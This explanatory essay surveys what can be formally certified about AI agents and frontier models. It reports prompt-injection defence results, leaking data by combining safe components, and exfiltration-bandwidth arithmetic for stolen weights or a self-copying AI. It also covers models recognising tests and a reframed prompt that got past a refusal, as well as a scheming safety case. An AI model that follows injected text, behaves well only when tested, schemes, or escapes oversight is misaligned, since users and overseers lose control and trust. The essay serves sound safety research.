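Some data-dependent tasks are compatible with a guarantee. Suppose a user wants a calendar entry if any of the last three emails contains a meeting request. The designers can limit the quarantined model to answering yes or no, so the emails can affect only which of two next steps the agent takes. Ten such answers allow at most 1,024 paths, and the designers can restrict all of them in advance.

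Other tasks are incompatible with the guarantee. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. If the file is untrusted, no design can let the agent do this and also ensure that untrusted text never determines its actions. Someone has to declare the file trustworthy, approve the action, or give up the task.

### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

AgentDojo makes fixed plans look better than they are, because only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. All 60 tasks in *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) require this. In these tasks, the agent also has to follow helpful instructions it encounters, such as an instruction on a checkout page to log in first.

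CaMeL completed none of these tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison. Without a defence, the three commercial models completed 52 to 60 percent, but 12 to 38 percent of attacks on them succeeded. DRIFT, which starts with a plan but can revise it, completed 30 to 37 percent with the same models, and up to 3 percent of attacks succeeded. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, offers no guarantee, but it completed 55 percent of the tasks, and 9 percent of attacks succeeded.

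A planner can prepare for some surprises by writing more branches. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies this idea to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The average plan contains about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. More capable models can write longer plans, so CaMeL's score of zero may rise. But a plan can't include a response to something the planner didn't anticipate, and every branch that lets untrusted data choose the next action weakens the protection a little.

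Checking a plan before it runs also lets an agent complete some tasks that would otherwise fail. Nikolaou and colleagues built a system that translates a plan into a finite set of states and verifies it before any tool runs. One of their policies forbids disconnecting a computer from the network without approval. If a plan omits the approval step, the verifier returns a counterexample and the model can add the step, whereas CaMeL would detect the problem only on reaching the forbidden call. The translation allows for more loop iterations than may occur, so the verifier can reject some safe plans.

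### Finer policies

Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks with newer models. Without policy checks, CaMeL completed 67 percent of the tasks with GPT-5.2 and 71 percent with MiMo-v2.5. Turning the checks on reduced this to 37.5 percent with both models, so using a better model than GPT-4o didn't prevent the loss. Their own agent, Randori, always has its checks on, and it completed 75 percent with GPT-5.2 and 65 percent with MiMo-v2.5. Because there were only 16 tasks, these completion rates are uncertain by about 20 points in either direction. Across three models, Randori resisted the attack in all but 2 of 1,296 attacked runs.

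Randori does better partly because its planner may "endorse" untrusted data, which means declaring it acceptable for a particular action. The planner decides this while writing the program, before it has seen any real data. When Garby and colleagues removed the option, MiMo-v2.5's score fell from 65 to 54 percent, so endorsement accounts for less than half of Randori's lead over CaMeL with that model. Both successful attacks involved a task in which the user tells the agent to make a payment that a file describes. The agent can do this task only if the file is endorsed, but it then has no way to check whether the file is genuine. Endorsement therefore recovers lost tasks by giving up the safety guarantee in those cases.

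*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes its actions as code in the programming language Scala instead of following a fixed plan. A compiler rejects any code that could reach a file or network connection without permission. Secret documents arrive in a sealed container, and the agent may process them only with functions that can't write files or send anything. The agent could summarise confidential contracts this way but couldn't leak them, even if the model itself were malicious.

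They report no significant loss in task performance. One reason is that they offer a different guarantee, under which untrusted text can still change the agent's plan as long as each new action stays within the agent's permissions. This lets the agent adapt, but it doesn't protect the user from permitted actions the user didn't want.

*APPA* (2026) offers another compromise by giving agents approved ways to continue after a policy blocks an action. Agents using it completed 64 to 91 percent of their tasks on other benchmarks, with no successful attacks in 1,320 protected runs. These results suggest that agents now lose less capability when restricted, though they can't be compared directly with AgentDojo scores. More detailed policies also give people more chances to make mistakes. As *SPA* (2026) points out, a guarantee built from separate rules for each tool depends on every rule being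 correct and complete.

### Safe parts in an unsafe whole

Suppose one agent can read customer records but can't send anything outside the company, while another can send email but can't see the records. Neither can leak a record alone, but they can leak one together if they can exchange messages.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, turns this into a theorem. Write u₁ for access to the records, u₂ for access to email, and f for the forbidden result. A single rule says that u₁ and u₂ together make f possible. Let cl(A) be everything that becomes possible from a set of abilities A. Then

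cl({u₁}) = {u₁} and cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, but cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}

The union of the sets is unsafe even though each set is safe alone. For agents, this means that certifying each component separately doesn't certify the system. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is old.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found the same failure in practice. When one CaMeL agent delegates work to another, the second treats the message as a trusted user request, even if it contains data the first agent had labelled untrusted. They fixed this by sending instructions and data through separate channels and keeping the labels attached. In their tests, 12.9 percent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 percent when each agent used it separately, and none after the fix. The fix lowered task success, but only modestly for the strongest models.

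Checking a whole system is quick if its rules are known. With n abilities and m rules that each have at most k requirements, computing everything the system can do takes time proportional to n + mk, or about 31,000 steps for 1,000 abilities and 10,000 rules with three requirements each. Spera also claims that it is co-NP-complete to decide whether a given set of abilities is minimally unsafe, meaning that removing any one ability would make it safe. This can't be right unless P = NP, because one can run the fast check on the set and then again with each ability removed. Listing all such sets can take exponential time, because their number can double with each requirement that either of two tools can meet.

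For an agent with a fixed set of tools, one check is enough. An agent that finds or writes new tools needs another check each time, and may have to give up a tool that is harmless on its own but unsafe in combination with those it already has. Labels on data reduce this loss, since they can allow an agent to use both the records and email while blocking only messages that contain records.

Such combinations may be common. Spera found that 42.6 percent of 900 recorded runs from two collections of multi-tool tasks included a step that needed several earlier results at once. Most such steps are presumably harmless, like booking a flight after checking both the price and the visa rules. But the check can detect a dangerous combination only if someone has written down the rule that produces it, and they may not have done so for a tool the agent has just discovered.

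## Which properties can be certified for frontier models?

Like the guarantees for restricted agents, most guarantees that anyone can give about a frontier model today come from ordinary software around the model. No certificate exists for the properties people care about most, such as never helping someone who means harm. The table lists properties from the easiest to certify to those that nobody knows how to certify.

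| Exact statement | Method | Main assumptions | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The server computes the model's mathematical function, within a set rounding error | Formal proof about the serving software | The chips behave as modelled | Research under way |
| This answer came from this model | Cryptographic proof, or random checks of the calculation | The provider has committed to fixed weights | Minutes for a full proof, milliseconds for random checks |
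| At most B bits leave the data centre each day | One-way links and a verified limiter | No data leaves by another route | Published designs |
| Every finished answer follows a given format | Software that blocks all other tokens | The blocking software is correct | In everyday use |
| With 95 percent confidence, the failure rate is below p | Random tests | Future use resembles the tests, and graders recognise failures | Works for common failures |
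| The model helps defenders but never attackers | None that looks only at the text | Someone can tell attackers from defenders | Impossible in some formal models |
| The model is honest and means well | None | People agree on a definition | No accepted definition |

### Running the model correctly

A deployed language model consists of its weights and the software that computes with them. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, points out that this software has an unusually clean specification for a large system. A transformer computes the next token as a well-defined mathematical function of its weights and the preceding tokens. Certifying the software means proving that it returns the same result as this function for every prompt it accepts.

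A short program could compute the function directly, but it would be far too slow for a public service, so providers use shortcuts. Prefix caching stores intermediate results for opening text that many prompts share. Paged attention splits stored results into blocks that can sit anywhere in memory. Continuous batching processes many users' requests together on one GPU and starts a new request as soon as another finishes. None of these shortcuts should change an answer, but a bug that mixed up two blocks could put one customer's text into another's reply.

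Donaldson and colleagues in London and at EPFL in Switzerland recently started a project called Keystone to build serving software with a machine-checked proof of correctness. ARIA funds it through the Safeguarded AI programme. Such a proof would also largely guarantee that users' data stay separate. It would show that the software computes a function whose only inputs are the weights and one user's text, so nobody else's text could affect the answer. But the proof wouldn't rule out leaks through timing. With prefix caching, an answer that starts unusually quickly may reveal that someone else recently sent the same opening text.

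Rounding complicates the specification because the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition, and a GPU may change that order when it handles more requests at once. If the two most likely tokens have scores of 5.0001 and 5.0000, an error of 0.0002 can reverse their ranking, which may change the rest of the answer. Engineers can keep the order of every addition constant, which may slow the server down, or they can allow a small error in the specification and accept that either token may be chosen when scores are nearly tied.

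Serving software also changes often, and each change can break the proof. Donaldson recalls that when the seL4 team added one feature to their kernel, verifying it again took about a person-year. He expects AI to reduce this work, because language models are good at repairing proofs.

The proof also depends on the hardware. Chip designers use commercial tools to check that two versions of a design are equivalent, and Donaldson's team found several bugs in such tools, including some that let a tool "prove" a false statement. Verified hardware may be getting cheaper, though. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) reports that one person used consumer AI subscriptions to build a system in five weeks, from the application down to a chip design ready for manufacture, and verified each layer to a stated standard. That person specializes in formal methods, and the paper doesn't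 claim that others could do the same.

A proof of this kind needn't get harder as models become more capable. It doesn't depend on what the weights have learned, so it can cover every possible set of weights for a given architecture, and a better model with the same architecture wouldn't need a new proof. But a verified server will still return dangerous advice if that is what the model computes.

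### Proving which model produced an answer

A provider could save money by substituting a smaller model, or show auditors an unbiased model while giving customers a biased one. A cryptographic proof of inference can rule this out. The client can check the proof quickly however large the model is, but producing it typically takes at least a thousand times as much computation as running the model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one result from a language model with up to 13 billion parameters.

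Anchuri and colleagues propose checking a small random part of the calculation instead:

1. The provider commits to the model's weights by publishing a short code that would not match any other weights.
2. For each answer, it commits in the same way to every intermediate value in the network.
3. The client picks a random output node. The provider reveals its value, the values of all the nodes that feed into it, and the weights between them. The client checks that the numbers agree.
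4. The client picks one of those earlier nodes at random and repeats the check, layer by layer, until it reaches the input.

The path has to run all the way from output to input. In the experiments, the values from two different models usually diverged only in late layers, so checking a single random node would often miss a substituted model. The client knows the true input, so the provider can't falsify that end of the path.

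This reduces the time to produce a proof from minutes to milliseconds, but the guarantee is weaker. The method is meant to detect a model that behaves very differently from the promised one. Anchuri and colleagues conjecture that it is hard to forge intermediate values that pass the checks. Several natural attempts at forgery failed on an image classifier and on Llama-2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, but this doesn't prove that every attempt would fail.

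Repeated checks help against a provider that cheats regularly. If each check had only a 10 percent chance of detecting the substitution, a provider that cheated on 50 checked answers would have about a 0.5 percent chance of escaping detection, while one that cheated on a single important answer would have a 90 percent chance. The checks also reveal some of the model's weights and internal values, which companies usually keep secret.

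Anchuri and colleagues offer a stronger method for a client with two providers, at least one of which is honest. If the providers' answers differ, the client repeatedly halves the range of steps to find the first one on which they disagree, then checks only that step. For a calculation of a trillion steps, the search takes about 40 rounds.

Governments may want similar evidence. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) study how states could check that others follow agreed rules, such as a ban on widely deploying a powerful model before evaluating its risks to international security. Many of the chip features and monitoring devices they consider have yet to be built or stress-tested. Proof of which model is running would show that the deployed model is the one evaluators examined.

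### Limiting what leaves the data centre

Another precise property is a daily limit on the amount of data leaving a facility. Such a limit would slow anyone trying to steal the model's weights, including an AI system trying to copy itself elsewhere. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked formal verification of security properties, such as preventing unauthorised data transfers, ninth in importance. It drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society.

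RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a facility meant to protect models against the most advanced state attackers. The design divides the system into separate parts and uses data diodes, which physically carry data in only one direction. Formally verified protocols govern what passes between the parts. A small limiter on the outgoing link would be much easier to verify than the model, because it only has to count bits.

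A limit on outgoing data protects a model's weights better when the system has little to send out. A model with a trillion parameters, stored with 8 bits each, takes up 8 trillion bits. If an internal research system may send out one megabyte a day, stealing the weights over that link would take about 2,700 years. A public service has to send out far more. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry up to 16.6 bits, so a billion answers a day of 500 tokens each can carry up to 8.3 trillion bits, which in principle is enough to send out all the weights in one day.

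Readable text can hide far less than this, and the thieves would have to collect the answers. If the provider also limited each account to a million tokens a day, one account would need at least 1,300 years, but 10,000 accounts working together could finish in 48 days. So the guarantee restricts a system with few outputs very little, but it protects a mass-market system much less.

The proof covers only the links in the model of the facility, so an employee could still carry out a disk. It also bounds only the amount of information that leaves, not its content, and instructions for making a weapon may fit into a few kilobytes.

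### The form of an answer

Developers can already guarantee the form of a model's answers. Before producing each token, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Ordinary software tracks the text so far, works out which tokens could still lead to a valid answer, and sets the probability of the rest to zero. If every answer must be "true" or "false", and the model gives "true" 30 percent, "false" 10 percent and "maybe" 60 percent, the software removes "maybe" and rescales the other two to 75 and 25 percent.

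The same method works for more complicated formats, such as a form with a date, an amount and an account number. The proof is by induction. The empty text can be completed to a valid answer, each permitted token keeps this true, and the software lets the model stop only when the text is valid. The proof holds for any weights, so it is no harder for a larger model. If there is a length limit, the software also has to leave enough room to finish, or the answer may be cut off.

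A valid answer can still be wrong. For example, a form that requires a whole number of milligrams will accept 500 when the right dose is 50. Strict formats may also make answers worse. In the example above, the model's best guess was that the answer was uncertain, but the user couldn't see this because of the format. Any free-text field also brings back the original problem, because it can contain anything a person might write.

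Developers can certify more than syntax when a program can check the finished answer. The program can confirm that every quotation appears word for word in the cited document, that a payment stays below a limit, or that a proof assistant accepts the proof a model has attached to its code. If the check fails, the system replaces the answer with a stock one, so a model that fails less often has fewer answers replaced. The guarantee covers only what the program checks, so a filter for the word "password" would still let through the same word spelled backwards.

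### Failure rates from testing

A guarantee about what an unrestricted model writes would require a proof about the network, and existing proofs cover only tiny changes to single inputs in much smaller models. Developers therefore test models to estimate how often they fail. A model with failure rate p passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. So if a million tests produce no failures, the rate is at most about 3 in a million, with 95 percent confidence. For a service that answers a billion queries a day, that allows up to 3,000 failures a day. Lowering that limit to one failure a day takes 3 billion tests without a failure, and lowering it to one a year takes about 1.1 trillion, as many as the queries the service answers in three years. If the million tests produce ten failures, the limit rises to about 17 in a million, or 17,000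 a day.

These figures assume that the grader recognises every failure and that the tests are independent. If an automated grader misses half of the failures at random, a million tests with no detected failures limit the true rate only to 6 in a million. If a program generates a million prompts from 1,000 templates, and the model tends to pass or fail all the prompts from a template together, the million tests are worth closer to 1,000 independent ones. The limit is then about 3 in 1,000, which allows three million failures a day.

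Above all, the tests have to resemble future use, but attackers deliberately search for prompts that the tests missed. Suppose one prompt in ten billion gets past a model's safeguards. A million random tests would miss all such prompts 99.99 percent of the time. An attacker who finds one can send it every day and publish it for others. The failure rate then depends on how many people use the prompt, not on how rare it is in random testing.

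Ordinary changes in use can have a similar effect. Suppose one type of medical question makes up a millionth of the test prompts, and the model answers 10 percent of such questions dangerously. The overall failure rate is 1 in 10 million, well within the limit. That limit was correct for the mix of queries it covered, but if a hospital app then raises the share of these questions to 1 percent, the failure rate becomes 1 in 1,000, or a million failures a day.

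A model that recognises tests, as Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes did, undermines testing because it may behave well in tests and differently elsewhere. If a model can reliably tell tests from real use, more tests of the same kind don't help. Developers can make tests harder to recognise by replaying real requests, but this is difficult for situations that have never occurred, such as an opportunity to escape human control.

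They can also grade a random sample of past conversations. Because the sample comes from actual use, including attacks, it gives a valid upper limit on the failure rate for that period if the graders are reliable. However, this method finds harm only after it has happened, and it doesn't guarantee the failure rate in future conversations.

### Harm that depends on who is asking

Some harms depend on more than the text of an answer. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) describe asking Claude Opus 5.5 how to make a coworker unhappy. It refused, but when they wrote that a coworker might be planning to do this to them and asked which strategies to expect, it gave a list. Someone who wants to hurt a coworker can ask the second question and use the list.

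Mattsson and colleagues ask whether a cleverer answer could help only the person with good intentions. They represent the situation as a game between a defender and an attacker in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Both know the rules, but working out the best strategy may be too hard for them. An AI system with unlimited computing power gives advice that both can read. The theorem states that three conditions can't all hold:

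1. The advice always lets the defender work out her best strategy.
2. In at least one game, the attacker still can't work out his.
3. The AI system can't tell the two apart, so both get the same advice and everything needed to interpret it.

For example, suppose a defender can guard either the front or the back door of a building. She loses 1 if the attacker comes through an unguarded front door, 3 if he comes through an unguarded back door, and nothing if he picks the guarded one. Her best strategy is to choose at random, guarding the front door a quarter of the time and the back door three quarters of the time. She then loses 0.75 on average whichever door he chooses.

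The attacker's best strategy must give the defender the same average loss whichever door she guards. If he chooses the front door with probability q, she loses 3(1 − q) on average by guarding the front and q by guarding the back. These are equal when q is three quarters. In a game with thousands of options, the hard part is finding out which of them matter. The attacker can learn this from the defender's best strategy, and then he only has to solve a system of linear equations.

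The theorem assumes that the attacker can compute everything the defender can and can also solve such equations. It covers only "generic" games, which don't have certain exact ties between options. The difference in difficulty is also fairly technical. An ordinary computer can find both strategies in polynomial time, and finding one without advice is only believed to be hard to speed up with parallel processors. Mattsson and colleagues therefore add a game in which the attacker's problem is NP-hard. The defender divides guards of different strengths between two targets, and the attacker's best strategy depends on whether the guards can be split into two equally strong groups. Advice that fully helps the defender also reveals whether such a split exists.

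"Harm" here means only that the attacker can work out his best strategy. A defender who follows the advice at the two doors loses 0.75 on average whatever the attacker knows, so the people at risk are those who don't follow it. For example, a defender who always guards the back door loses 0.5 on average to an attacker who picks doors at random, but 0.75 to an attacker who uses his best strategy.

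A second model concerns information instead of computation. A treasure is in one of two places, and only the AI system knows which. The defender and the attacker each search one place. If only one of them picks the right place, that person gets the whole treasure, worth 1. Otherwise each gets half. Without advice, each expects ½. If the system tells only the defender, she always picks the right place, and the attacker also picks it half the time, so she expects ¾. If it tells both, each gets ½, the same as without advice.

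Public advice can still favour the defender if only she can use it. In another of their games, the defender's choice alone determines the outcome in half of all situations, and the attacker's choice alone does in the other half. If the AI system publicly describes only situations of the first kind, the defender's expected result rises from ½ to ¾. Describing every situation would return it to ½. Outside such games, it can be hard to tell which facts only defenders can use. For example, instructions for fixing a flaw in a program may also show attackers where the flaw is.

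Even an AI system that tries to help can make things worse if it can't commit to staying silent. Suppose an attacker doesn't know whether a defender is strong or weak, and so risks only a minor attack. The system will announce when the defender is strong, because that deters the attacker. But the attacker can then infer from silence that the defender is weak, and launch a major attack. In the example by Mattsson and colleagues, the defender's average result falls from 2 to −3.5.

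A verifier that sees only prompts and answers therefore can't establish that a model helps defenders without helping attackers. Someone also has to find out who is asking. Developers already limit early access to some frontier models to organisations they have approved. A model could also ask questions that a genuine victim could answer easily, or the provider could encrypt advice so that only a known defender can read it. Any guarantee then depends on the identity check, and Mattsson and colleagues point out that attackers may invent experiences or behave well for a while to gain access.

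Capability matters here, unlike in the halting problem. The conflict in these models arises because the AI system has information its users lack or can compute something they can't. A weaker system would help neither side. The more a system can do that people can't do for themselves, the more often its developers have to choose between withholding help, checking who is asking, and accepting some misuse.

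### Honesty and good intentions

Researchers don't agree on what a proof of a model's honesty should show. Proving that the model never says anything false would establish accuracy, which is different from honesty. A model could fail that standard by sincerely repeating a mistake from its training data, or meet it while misleadingly recommending an investment by listing only its true advantages. Another candidate is that the model says only what it believes, but researchers also haven't agreed on how to identify a network's beliefs.

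Good intentions are harder still, because they concern why a system acts as it does. A model that helps people because its training made it care about them may give the same answers in every test as one that helps only until it has a chance to do something else. A definition based on behaviour would have to cover situations that haven't happened yet, while one based on internal values would need a theory of what counts as an intention in a neural network.

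Developers can certify narrower substitutes for honesty, such as that every quotation is genuine. These can be valuable, but a model could meet all of them and still mislead people in ways nobody thought to formalise.

### What developers offer instead

Developers increasingly justify their decisions with a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI announced that it had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a review before moving from research to use by staff, and again before release. Unlike a formal proof, a safety case can include test results, expert judgement and facts about how a company supervises its models. No program can check it, so its reliability depends on the people who review it.

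One public example is Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by scheming, or secretly pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend. In outline, the argument is:

1. To cause severe harm this way, a model needs both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances.
2. In tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.
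3. It therefore can't cause severe harm by scheming.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a three-month review of the argument by six outside reviewers, which took about four person-months of work. They praised its clarity and the decision to publish the tests, but found that several terms were too vague to assess. Google DeepMind hadn't defined "severe harm", so the reviewers chose their own threshold, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. The case also didn't specify whether "the model" included tools, long-term memory and safeguards, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

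The reviewers also disputed the first premise. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, causing estimated losses of at least $2 billion in Britain alone. In 2012, a programming error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. The CrowdStrike losses are well above the reviewers' own threshold, though Knight Capital's are below it. Both events were accidents, but they show that someone with access to the right system can do enormous damage in a single step. An AI system with such access might not need to hide anything beforehand.

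Safety arguments based on a model's inability also hold only temporarily. Situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth make a model more useful, so developers are working to improve abilities that the safety case assumes the model lacks. The reviewers recommend that a safety case state which observations would make it invalid. Once a model has these abilities, its developers have to argue that it is safe because of the restrictions around it or because of its intentions, and nobody knows how to certify intentions.

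The US standards agency also favours a security model in which people continually monitor and update AI systems. In June 2026, it announced a proof that extends Gödel's reasoning to AI, and presented the proof as support for this approach (NIST, 2026). Developers can monitor a model and still verify the software that runs it. Monitoring lets people correct assumptions that no longer hold, such as that a test sample resembles actual use. But it usually detects a failure only after it has happened, which may be acceptable for a mistake in a summary but not for a catastrophe.
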